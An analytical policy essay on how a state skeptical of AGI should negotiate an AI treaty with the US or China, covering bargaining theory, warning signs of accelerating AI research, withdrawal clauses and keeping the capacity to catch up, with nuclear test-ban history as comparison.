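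In an AI treaty, the states would divide permitted computing power and exemptions, and each scheduled review would be a round of bargaining. A skeptic may concede too much in the first round. In the example, if the territory had no effect on military strength, the weaker state would give up ten points at once, and the stronger state could get no more by threatening war. If the territory does affect strength, the weaker state should give up only one point. A government that thinks AI has little to do with power will treat computing power like any other trade good and make the equivalent of the ten-point concession. If it is wrong, that concession weakens it, and its partner can then demand more.

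Some of the partner's promises may also be impossible to keep. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, studies cases in which a temporarily weak state offers a stronger rival future concessions to avoid a war. Once the weak state becomes strong enough, it has no reason to keep making them. The rival can foresee this and may fight while it is still stronger.

Suppose two states have 100 units to divide, and each could secure 40 by fighting. Cooperation is worth the remaining 20. If one state expects to secure 70 in the next round, it won't accept less then, so it can credibly promise its rival at most 30. The rival will reject that promise because it can get 40 by fighting now. If the rising state expected to secure only 55, it could credibly promise 45, and the two could agree. Powell shows more generally that bargaining fails when one side's power grows from one round to the next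 by more than the surplus from cooperating.

For a skeptical state, the equivalent of fighting may be refusing to sign, or leaving while it still can. A convinced state might promise the skeptic a share of the wealth from AGI in return for restraint today. The skeptic can count on only as much of that share as it could still force its partner to pay after AGI arrives, so it should prefer benefits it receives before then.

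A limit can make bargaining easier by slowing the shift in power. If the rising state gains 30 units over three rounds instead of one, each step is smaller than the surplus of 20, and the two sides can reach an agreement every time. But salami tactics work the same way, and the skeptic still loses 30 units even though it avoids a crisis.

Fearon and Powell disagree about how dangerous sudden jumps in power are. In Fearon's model, even a small jump can cause a war if the states care enough about the future. Powell shows that this happens because the losses from war become negligible in that case. If war always destroys a fixed fraction d of what the states are fighting over, only a jump of at least d / (1 − d) can cause one. For example, if war would destroy a fifth of it, bargaining breaks down only if one state's chance of winning rises by at least 25 percentage points. AGI might cause a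 shift that large, but a slightly larger allowance of chips would not.

In both models, the states know how resources affect their chances in a war. A skeptical state may misjudge this, so it could accept demands that a better-informed state would fight.

### Suspicion in Washington and Beijing

Many Chinese observers already suspect that American proposals are meant to protect an American lead. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, by a participant in unofficial talks between the two countries, reports that some of them think Washington asks for guardrails when its lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is overwhelming. They also doubt that an agreement would survive Congress or the next election.

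Amodei's September essay strengthened these suspicions. It warned that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger the world, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). That article attributes Beijing's angry reply to the foreign ministry, while Stan attributes it to the commerce ministry. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes experts who think that Americans calling for a slowdown and those opposing one both want to contain China. Qi's newspaper, Global Times, is state-run, so the article is better evidence of the official line than of private opinion.

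The Fudan researchers suspect that Anthropic had a commercial motive when it called for a coordinated slowdown or pause on June 4, 2026, three days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public. They argue that the call also advertised the company's technical strength to investors, and they quote analysts who think a pause would keep new competitors out.

Anthropic argues that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on the National Security Council under President Biden, wants Washington to widen the gap before it seeks an agreement. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he writes that China would then have little leverage. Washington would apply pressure first and negotiate guardrails later, which is the reverse of what the pattern would predict for a small lead. But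 a Chinese reader could reasonably conclude from these arguments that the resulting treaty would favor the United States.

The US government's behavior fits the suspicion less well. If Washington saw a limit as a way to lock in its lead, it should be proposing one. Instead, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on September 8 that the United States could not pause because China would not, as quoted in Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The think tank also points out that Washington has restricted releases by American laboratories while exempting Chinese open models from its testing framework. One of those restrictions, the June order against Anthropic's newest models, could have been a safety measure or an attempt to keep the technology from foreigners. The Fudan researchers note that it barred access by anyone who was not a US national.

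Even if the Chinese suspicion is right and an offer is a plot to contain a rival, it should still raise a skeptic's estimate of AGI's importance, because a government that makes sacrifices to protect its lead in AI must think the lead is valuable. A commercial motive would be a better reason for skepticism, since a company could profit from exaggerating what AI will do. An offer from the US government would therefore be stronger evidence than an essay by a chief executive, but Washington has not yet made one.

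Americans wary of China suspect that Beijing won't accept a serious limit and that it would break one if it did, and these suspicions need separate tests. McGuire cites leading Chinese military strategists who describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and who believe Soviet concessions in arms talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. When the two governments discussed AI in 2024, Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about export controls.

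There is good evidence that China is reluctant to accept a limit. An analyst quoted in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) said Beijing was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. On December 2, Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "Development is paramount" (Faisal, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, 2026). But advisers do not make the final decision, and China has suggested terms of its own. The Center for American Progress reports that a state television post set two conditions for the September talks: the two sides should distinguish real security threats from ordinary competition, and any rules should bind American companies too.

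The evidence that China would cheat is much weaker. McGuire asserts that China has a poor record of keeping its arms control commitments, but it has never signed a limit on AI that it could break. Its open resistance counts slightly against the charge, since a government that planned to ignore a treaty would have less reason to resist signing one. But this offers little reassurance, because a government can stop resisting once it sees an advantage in signing, as the Soviet Union did in 1971. China's agreement in 2024 that humans would control decisions to use nuclear weapons is weak evidence either way, because neither side gave up much.

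Each side's fears make the other's harder to settle. McGuire believes China would be more likely to comply if it feared that superior American models would catch it cheating, but trying to widen the American lead for that purpose would confirm what many Chinese observers suspect. Geopolitechs also reports that some Chinese experts fear joint testing would become a way to spy on their companies, and that they would probably reject any inspection that exposed a model's inner workings. Yet a skeptical China would need the same kind of access to American laboratories to make sure it was not being cheated.

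## Noticing the mistake and leaving in time

A state that suspects it has been cheated, or has changed its mind about AGI, can leave if the treaty allows withdrawal. But it may be too late by then, because the rival may already have AGI and the state still has to wait out a notice period and rebuild its program.

### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time between AGI becoming decisive for the rival and the skeptical state having an adequate answer. Start the clock on the day the rival first has AGI. The rival needs some time to turn its lead into power, by building weapons, breaking into networks or taking over markets. Meanwhile, the skeptical state has to notice, decide to leave, wait out the notice period and catch up. The window is therefore

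time to notice + time to decide + notice period + catch-up time − time the rival needs to turn its lead into power.

If the result is zero or less, the state has its answer before the rival can use its lead.

Suppose the state takes six months to notice its mistake and three more to decide to leave, and the rival needs 18 months to turn its lead into power. The state is seven months behind when it gives notice and, like the follower in the earlier example that could copy its rival, needs 14 months to catch up. If it must give four months' notice before leaving, the exposure window is 6 + 3 + 4 + 14 − 18 = 9 months. If it must give 12 months' notice, the window is 17 months.

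These figures assume that the rival makes no progress during the notice period. If it is cheating, or has found a way to improve within the limit, the gap widens while the state waits. With four months' notice, the state then ends up 11 months behind and needs 22 months to catch up. With twelve months' notice, it ends up 19 months behind and needs 38.

| The rival during the notice period | Window with 4 months' notice | Window with 12 months' notice |
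|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 9 months | 17 months |
| Advances at today's pace | 17 months | 41 months |

If the rival doubles its speed and the state can't, leaving the treaty will never close the window. The state would need another defense, such as better-protected networks or a nuclear arsenal that is harder to find.

A state that can prove cheating may not have to wait. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if one side seriously breaches a two-party treaty, the other has the right to suspend or end it. This right doesn't help if the rival reached AGI within the rules, or if nobody can prove that it broke them.

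How long a rival needs to use its lead depends on the kind of harm. It might need years to build new weapons but only weeks to start breaking into networks. If the rival needs three months instead of 18, the window under a four-month notice period grows from nine months to 24. No realistic exit clause would protect the state from a window that long, so it should have its cyber defenses ready before it signs.

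The early nuclear age shows how much this time matters. The Soviet Union made its atomic project a top priority in August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, and tested a bomb four years later. The United States had a monopoly throughout but did not gain control over Soviet policy, partly because it had only about nine bombs in mid-1946. A country with AGI could copy the system as fast as it could find chips, so a skeptical state shouldn't count on having four years.

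Early warning is the best way to shorten the window. If the state notices six months before the rival has AGI, instead of six months after, the first figure in the table falls from nine months to minus three, so the state is ready in time.

### Which signs to watch

The speed of research inside the leading laboratories is probably the earliest useful sign, because a rival that automated its AI research would do so before that research produced new weapons. The most thorough measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for 11 weeks, who interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

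According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates from benchmarks that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, but other choices of method give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

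This sign could cause a false alarm, because better benchmark scores may not carry over to messier work, and one company's speedup may not be general. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other laboratories' models. The sign could also give false comfort, because Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on many of its benchmarks, which leaves little room for those tests to show further improvement.

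A doubling in the pace of AI progress may also be a bigger change than it seems, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see its redacted parts. AI improves through more computing power and better methods. If each used to account for half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double. In a simple model where researchers' labor and their experiments matter equally, improving methods three times as fast with the same experiments takes 3², or nine, times the labor. Cotra thinks the labor needed may now be around ten times as much, because the easiest discoveries have already been made.

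Cotra warns that if this acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. A state that took six months to notice its mistake and three to decide what to do would have used nine months of that year before giving notice of withdrawal. But a skeptic can reply that, in the same model, reaching four times the old pace would require methods to improve seven times as fast, which would take 49 times the original labor. Copies of an AI might supply that labor, but they would need chips that the laboratory also wants for experiments.

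Paid work offers a second sign that is easier for outsiders to check. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that human professionals, mostly freelancers, had completed in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours. They gave AI agents the same instructions, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 met it on 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

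Some of that rise comes from changes in the test rather than in the models. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes the July round, in which Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1 percent. In that round, a second AI criticized the agents' work and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, while the other models had $50. A government following the index should ask how much of each increase would remain under the old set-up and budget.

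The index can also miss what matters most to a state. It leaves out jobs that require talking to a client, and its projects have little to do with AI research or cyber operations. METR dates the start of Anthropic's faster progress to October 2025, when the index stood at 2.5 percent. A government watching only the index would have seen nothing unusual then.

Other tests of real work still support the skeptic. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its capabilities index. This is good evidence that AGI has not arrived, but weaker evidence that it is far away, because a model can speed up research a great deal without being able to replace an employee.

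Figures on code and staff opinion are easy to find but hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. In a discussion of an analysis by Kwa, one participant notes that if engineers had spent half their time on other work, and that work were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could at most double their output. So either the other work has sped up too, or much of the extra code is worth little. METR (2026) found in May that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the risk because of its small sample and question framing, among other problems.

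Even specialists' forecasts go out of date quickly. METR estimates the length of the software tasks that a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long they would take a human expert. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, predicted in January that this figure would rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. A model released within weeks reached an estimated 12 hours, and by March Cotra considered the forecast much too low. The test was also running out of tasks hard enough to measure progress, so the true figure for that model could have been anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours.

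A rival's silence can be a sign too. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin, correctly, that they must be working on a bomb. A laboratory that stops releasing its best models or publishing its methods might have a similar reason, or it might only be protecting its profits. The Soviet Union started a modest program within months of Flyorov's letter but gave it top priority only after the bombing of Hiroshima, three years later. Allowing three months to decide may therefore be optimistic.

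A government can save time by agreeing in advance how it will respond to signs that decisive AGI is near. Suppose it puts the probability that decisive AGI is a year away at 10 percent, and each sign it watches for has an 80 percent chance of appearing if that is true and a 20 percent chance if it isn't. It should raise its estimate to 31 percent after one sign and to 64 percent after two. It might order chips and recall researchers after the first sign, as far as the treaty allows, and give notice of withdrawal only after the second. These figures assume that the signs are independent. METR's estimate and the record score on the Remote Labor Index both concern Anthropic's models, so together they are weaker evidence than two independent signs.

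### Why public signs come late

Public signs come late because companies use their strongest models internally first. METR (2026) recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on September 23, but the public could not read them until November 9, when Anthropic released the model. Even METR had only limited access to the model and some information from the company.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows a longer delay. In November, METR judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15, almost four months earlier, had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A state that waited for that judgment before giving four months' notice would have left almost eight months after July 15.

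Public documents can also be more reassuring than private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. It thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement wasn't false, but a foreign government reading it would have thought the company was more certain than it was.

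Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looks only at public models can argue that progress has been steady apart from one jump. Adding recent unreleased internal models makes the acceleration much harder to dismiss.

The redactions in METR's assessment are a harder problem, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic described its cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." They included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A skeptical government would most want this information, but a company has good reason to withhold it from any government whose own developers might use it. Everyone else has to rely on METR's judgment, and METR acknowledges that it could lose future access by criticizing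 redactions.

Information rights in the treaty could shorten the delay. A skeptical state should ask for at least these:

- Inspectors test each side's most capable internal models on a fixed schedule, whether or not the company plans to release them.
- Each side reports how much computing power goes to training, to experiments and to serving customers.
- A developer reports within days when a model passes an agreed test, such as completing an AI research project without help.
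- Inspectors can report their conclusions to both governments even when a company withholds the evidence.

Companies have already accepted something like the first of these rights. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and to non-public data on how they used AI. METR designed the exercise to repeat at intervals rather than follow product releases. The second right may be harder to get. Partway through METR's autumn assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety.

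A skeptical China would have no reason to trust an American nonprofit that depends on American companies for access. It could ask to put its own inspector on a joint panel. The panel would see the evidence under strict secrecy and send each government only a short finding. The United States would want the same in Chinese laboratories. Some details would probably leak, so both sides would agree only if they thought the warning was worth that risk. In the worked example, learning of AGI after one month instead of six would cut the exposure window from nine months to four.

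### Leaving when circumstances change

Most treaties on dangerous weapons let members leave. Finke surveyed nine arms control and environmental treaties in July 2026 and found that none set conditions for ending the whole agreement. They mainly cover what happens when a member wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its goal.

A state that signs a treaty with no exit clause has limited grounds for leaving. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it can generally leave only if the other parties consent, the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A fundamental change of circumstances can also justify leaving, but only if the parties did not foresee it. A skeptical state could hardly make that argument about AGI, since the possibility of AGI was the reason for the treaty.

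Many arms control treaties let a member withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. The member usually judges this for itself, which protects its freedom of action. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Other governments may still reject the reasons given. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, then suspended it one day before it took effect. In 2003 it claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice. Many states still don't recognize the withdrawal.

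Finke proposes a withdrawal clause of this kind with four months' notice. Among 86 agreements in an earlier study by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau, about 28 percent had notice periods no longer than that. Finke chose four months because it is the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data center. Finke is concerned that a country outside the treaty could suddenly get enough chips to compete, and the members would need time to stay ahead of it. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave the clause out.

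The proposal therefore protects members from outsiders, while a skeptical state mainly needs protection from its partner and from its own mistaken beliefs. The state should ask negotiators to list new evidence about AGI among the extraordinary events, such as inspectors finding that a member's AI can do most AI research unaided. Otherwise its partner could argue that nothing extraordinary had happened and the state had merely changed its mind.

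A longer notice period can help the skeptic, because if the leader is the one to leave, 12 months' notice gives the skeptic a year's warning. The best arrangement for a follower may be long notice with a right to prepare while it runs. If the state can do eight of its 14 months of catching up during a 12-month notice period, the exposure window is nine months, the same as with four months' notice and no preparation. But the leader would have the same right and might use it better.

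### Time limits and the ban on bombing from balloons

Under a fixed term, the treaty ends on a set date unless the parties renew it. The rest of Finke's proposal sets a five-year term, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on those conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This protects a state that fears being trapped in the treaty, provided it can wait for the term to end. Finke warns that developers who expect no renewal could spend the last part of the term preparing for a race.

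A fixed term might appeal to a skeptic now, as it did to delegates in 1899, because it allows for uncertainty about how a technology will develop. The first Hague Peace Conference agreed to ban dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons, or by similar new methods. An early version would have made the ban permanent, but William Crozier, an American army captain, urged a limit of five years. Balloons could not be steered or aimed, so states lost little by giving them up as weapons. Crozier thought later aircraft might strike accurately enough to shorten wars and save lives, but that nobody could yet know whether they would.

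The ban lapsed in 1905. By the second Hague conference in 1907, the Wright brothers had flown, and France and Germany had steerable airships. The conference renewed the ban until the end of a third conference, but France, Germany, Russia, Italy and Japan did not sign. The third conference never met. In 1911 an Italian pilot dropped bombs on Libya from an airplane.

The time limit let each government decide again when it knew more, as Crozier wanted. But support for the ban collapsed as soon as aircraft became useful, so the time limit did little to help those who wanted to prevent aerial bombing. A five-year frontier limit could lose support in the same way if AGI began to look achievable in the fourth year. The balloon ban was also much safer to accept than a frontier limit would be, because it restricted only one use of aircraft. Every country was still free to build them, so a signatory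 that changed its mind had nothing to catch up on.

*Loosening the Ties That Bind* (2001), by the political scientist Koremenos, models states that expect to gain from cooperating but don't know how the gains will be divided. A limited term lets them see how the agreement works out and then renegotiate. In the model, the term should be shorter when the uncertainty is greater, and longer when renegotiating is difficult or when chance events make it hard to tell what the agreement has done. Koremenos later studied a random sample of treaties and found that states facing more uncertainty were more likely to limit a treaty's duration.

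One of Koremenos's cases is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to last indefinitely. Italy and West Germany objected because they would be giving up nuclear weapons without knowing how much that would harm them. The parties settled on 25 years, followed by a conference to decide on an extension, and in 1995 they made the treaty permanent. A skeptical state is in much the same position as Italy and West Germany, but 25 years would be far too long for an AI treaty. Koremenos's model also counts against a very short term. A year might not be long enough to tell whether the treaty caused a slowdown or the slowdown would have happened anyway.

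### Reviews, triggers and an exit that leads nowhere

A review conference meets at set intervals to consider changes. If the state can leave only at a review, it waits on average half the interval to leave, which is six months for yearly reviews and 30 months for five-yearly ones. Reviews suit a government whose view of AGI changes gradually, because it can raise its doubts without accusing anyone or announcing a crisis. Their weakness is that a stronger partner takes a little more in each round of bargaining, as described earlier.

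An automatic trigger would release the parties when a specified event occurred, such as proof that someone had trained a model above the ceiling. It would protect a state that is slow to decide, because leaving would require neither a decision nor a notice period. The parties would have to agree on who confirms the event, and a false alarm could end the treaty by mistake. A trigger tied to approaching AGI would also free the leader when a race was most dangerous. Negotiators could reduce this danger if the trigger lifted only the limits on buying chips and building data centers, and left the ceiling on training in place.

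*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the strictest design. This draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Article XV lets a state withdraw on 12 months' notice, but the state must show that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. It could still face enforcement after leaving, ranging from sanctions to the disruption of a project that threatens to produce superintelligence.

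A skeptic that left such an agreement still could not catch up, so leaving would not close the exposure window. The design protects people who fear that any country's superintelligence could escape control. It could also protect the skeptic, because its rival could not leave and start racing either, but only if someone could enforce the agreement against the rival. The United States and China would lead the draft's executive council, and each might be able to deter the other. A smaller state would be bound by their decisions and could do little if either broke the rules.

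The table applies the worked example to each design, on the assumptions that the rival makes no progress until the treaty ends and that the state realizes its mistake at a random point between reviews or within the term.

| Exit design | Exposure window | Whom it protects most |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal on 4 months' notice | 9 months | A follower that notices late |
| Withdrawal on 12 months' notice | 17 months | The states that stay |
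| Yearly review with a right to leave | About 8 months | A state whose beliefs change gradually |
| Five-year term with no earlier exit | 32 months on average | The convinced state, until the term ends |
| Automatic trigger | 2 months | A state that decides slowly |
| Draft superintelligence agreement | Leaving does not close it | Anyone who fears loss of control |

### Whether easy exit makes the limit worthless

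A limit may be valuable to a convinced state even if the skeptic can leave whenever it likes, because the skeptic might never sign a stricter treaty. Suppose the limit is worth 10 points a year to the convinced state. A treaty with no exit would last ten years, but the skeptic has only a 20 percent chance of signing it, so it is worth 20 points on average. If an easy exit raises the chance of signing to 70 percent and the treaty lasts four years on average, it is worth 28 points. The treaty with an easy exit remains the better choice as long as it lasts at least about three years on average.

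An exit right may also discourage cheating. Finke argues that states are more likely to violate a treaty that leaves them too little control over their own decisions. The convinced state would rather have a partner announce its departure while inspectors are still in its data centers than stay in the treaty and secretly train a forbidden model.

But the objection is right about timing, because the skeptic is most likely to leave when AGI looks close, which is when the convinced state needs the limit most. If only the treaty without an exit lasts through the final year before AGI, and that year is worth an extra 50 points because safety work matters most then, that treaty's value rises from 20 points to 30, making it slightly better than the treaty with an easy exit.

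The convinced state can avoid some of this by keeping some of a departing state's obligations in force. Inspections and incident reports could continue for a year after a withdrawal, so that neither side has to guess what the other is building. The treaty could also let a dissatisfied member demand a higher ceiling before it leaves. A follower could then close some of the gap while the new ceiling still held the leader back.

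## Keeping the ability to catch up

The exposure window in the earlier example is nine months if the state can start catching up on the day it leaves the treaty, but 45 months if it first has to spend a year rebuilding. A state can shorten the rebuilding with latent capacity, meaning chips, staff, knowledge and plans that it keeps within the limit so that development can restart quickly.

### What a state can keep

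In that example the follower moves at 1.5 times the leader's speed. Each month of rebuilding adds three months to the time it needs to catch up, because the month itself passes and the follower then needs two more to match the progress the leader made in that month. The estimates below are rough guesses for a state that would need a year to rebuild from nothing.

| Asset | Ready after, if lost | Ready after, if kept | How fast it decays | Cost to a government that expects never to need it |
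|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and data-center sites | 12 months | 3 months | Over many years | Low if ordinary computing fills them |
| Chips in civilian use | 10 months | 2 months | Within months | Low while customers pay, high if the state has to buy replacements |
| Research group at permitted scale | 9 months | 3 months | Within a year or two of stopping | Salaries and a modest share of the chips |
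| Staff who can run large systems | 6 months | 1 month | Over two or three years | Low if cloud companies employ them |
| Tested restart plan | 4 months | 1 month | Within a year without practice | A few planners and a yearly exercise |

The state can work on all of these at once, so the slowest one determines when it can restart. Keeping the sites cuts rebuilding from 12 months to ten, and keeping the chips as well cuts it only to nine, because the state still has no research group. If it keeps everything, it can restart in three months. It then catches up in 23 months, compared with 41 if it keeps only the hardware and 50 if it keeps nothing. Hardware is the expensive part, so a government that saves money on people and planning wastes much of what it has spent on chips.

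Chips lose value fastest. By Epoch AI's figures for the largest data centers, a fixed stock of chips halves relative to the leader's every five to eight months. A reserve bought at signing and stored in a warehouse would be nearly useless after three years. If the chips serve hospitals and banks instead, the revenue pays for their replacements, although the state may need months to gather and connect them for training.

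The table omits the ability to evaluate AI models because that ability helps a state notice a mistake sooner but doesn't shorten the time to rebuild. A few dozen specialists can stay in practice by testing models that anyone can buy or download, but they have to keep writing new tests as models become too capable for the old ones.

A research group working under a limit keeps some skills better than others. When the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons from 1958 to 1961, its laboratories kept developing and stockpiling new ones by extrapolating from earlier tests. According to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's official history, *Defense's Nuclear Agency 1947–1997*, some of these weapons had faults that the laboratories missed, and work on truly new designs largely stopped. AI researchers limited to small models would probably also keep up with known methods but miss problems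 that appear only at large scale.

### The safeguards of 1963

Readiness can slip, as it did during the same pause. President Dwight Eisenhower had asked the military and the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons program, to stay ready to resume testing, but by January 1960 the Pentagon no longer thought it worthwhile to keep its Pacific proving ground ready to restart within 12 months. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. President John F. Kennedy authorized underground tests that month, but atmospheric tests began only in April 1962, according to the Arms Control Association. Kennedy's reluctance caused part of that delay.

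In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The American service chiefs disliked the idea at first. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara* (1963), written in July, called such a treaty militarily disadvantageous and warned that leaving it would be hard in practice. American experts would have to agree that the Soviets had cheated, the government would need proof it could show the world, and friendly countries would press it to overlook the violation.

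A month later the chiefs supported ratification. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* accepted that the United States would never overtake the Soviet lead in very large weapons under the treaty, while the Soviets could probably catch up in small ones by testing underground. The chiefs thought the political gains, such as a deeper split between Moscow and Beijing, outweighed this. But they made their support conditional on four safeguards:

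- A. An aggressive program of underground tests.
- B. Modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists.
- C. Facilities and resources to resume atmospheric tests promptly.
- D. Better detection of violations and better intelligence on Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

Their most serious worry was that "euphoria" in the West would weaken its vigilance. In his *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views*, Kennedy (1963) promised to test underground, maintain the laboratories, stay ready to resume the banned tests and improve detection. These assurances won over Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader in the Senate, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*.

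Readiness for atmospheric tests lapsed first. The two agencies planned a rehearsal near Johnston Island in the Pacific for October 1964, with aircraft and unloaded weapons (New Zealand Press Association's *Nuclear Tests*). By 1965 they could resume some tests within two months of an order. In October 1969, they cut the program because of budget pressure and changing technical needs. They ended joint exercises, halved contractor support and disposed of most of the equipment. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Nevada Operations Office Planning Directive for Off-Continent Activities* (1970) projected that the response time would rise to five or six months for simpler tests and 12 to 14 months for some high-altitude ones.

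In January 1976 President Gerald Ford redefined the safeguard as a "basic capability" to resume atmospheric testing, dropping the word "promptly". In a review of the 15 months to September 1976, the Joint Chiefs of Staff rated support for the safeguard as adequate, and support for the laboratories and underground tests as only marginally adequate (*Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing*, 1980). Congress ended atmospheric readiness in 1993 by forbidding any spending on it. In December 2025, after President Trump had said that the United States would resume nuclear testing, Congress was still keeping a ban on atmospheric tests in a defense bill (The Washington Times, 2025).

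The other safeguards lasted longer. Underground tests continued until September 1992, though a treaty negotiated in 1974 limited their size. A Pentagon official told Congress in 1971 that without underground tests, the newest American missiles might have been only a fraction as effective against defended targets. The United States can now resume testing within 24 to 36 months of a presidential decision, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*. Congress set up a program in 1993 to preserve the laboratories' expertise without tests, but the GAO, the government's auditor, noted in July 2026 that many of the laboratories' science facilities are decades old. Detection gained importance, and in 1990 the Senate split that safeguard into two, one for monitoring explosions and one for intelligence.

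The capacities that lasted were useful every year. Underground tests improved missiles, the laboratories maintained the arsenal, and the monitors watched other countries' tests. Readiness to resume atmospheric tests was only insurance, and the government cut it heavily within six years, even though it thought nuclear weapons mattered enormously. The cut may have been sensible, since underground tests had made atmospheric ones less important and the treaty held. But a government that doubts AGI would probably cut capacity held only in reserve even sooner, so it should prefer capacity that somebody needs anyway.

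### What Japan gets from nuclear latency

A state has nuclear latency if it could build nuclear weapons but has not. Japan, for example, can enrich uranium, separate plutonium and launch large rockets. It owns about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it in Britain and France. The eight or nine tonnes in Japan would be enough for about a thousand bombs, based on the international inspectors' guideline of eight kilograms per bomb. The inspectors monitor this material, and Japan has belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1976. Estimates of how long Japan would need to build a weapon range from less than a year to about five years.

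Japan's potential to make nuclear weapons is insurance against losing American protection. An internal foreign policy paper of 1969 recommended that Japan stay without nuclear weapons for the time being but keep the economic and technical potential to make them. This potential also gives Japan some bargaining power. In December 1964, ten weeks after China's first nuclear test, Prime Minister Satō Eisaku told the American ambassador that it was only common sense to have nuclear weapons if others did. President Lyndon Johnson assured him of American protection the next month. Washington had other reasons to protect Japan, so Satō's remark doesn't fully explain the assurance.

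Tristan Volpe, a political scientist who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues in his work on nuclear latency that a state bargains best when it has a moderate ability to build nuclear weapons. Other states doubt that it could build one if that ability is too small, and doubt its promise not to if the ability is too great. The same should be true of AI. A skeptical state that would need four years to catch up can't credibly threaten to leave when its partner demands a larger share at a review. If it could catch up in two years, its partner would have more reason to moderate those demands. If it could restart within days, its partner might doubt that it had stopped.

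AI latency is weaker insurance than Japan's nuclear latency, because an AI program that restarts five years late may never catch up with its rival. Japan's plutonium will still be usable decades from now, and a bomb built five years late can still deter an attack.

### Capacity that looks like preparation to break out

A short restart time reassures a skeptical state, but it gives the state's partner less warning if the skeptic decides to cheat. The skeptic's short restart time also makes cheating much less attractive to the partner. Suppose both states have reached the ceiling, inspectors take two months to notice a secret restart, and the convinced state can restart in three months. If the convinced state cheats and the skeptic needs 12 months to restart, the convinced state gets an 11-month head start. If the skeptic also needs only three months, the head start is two months.

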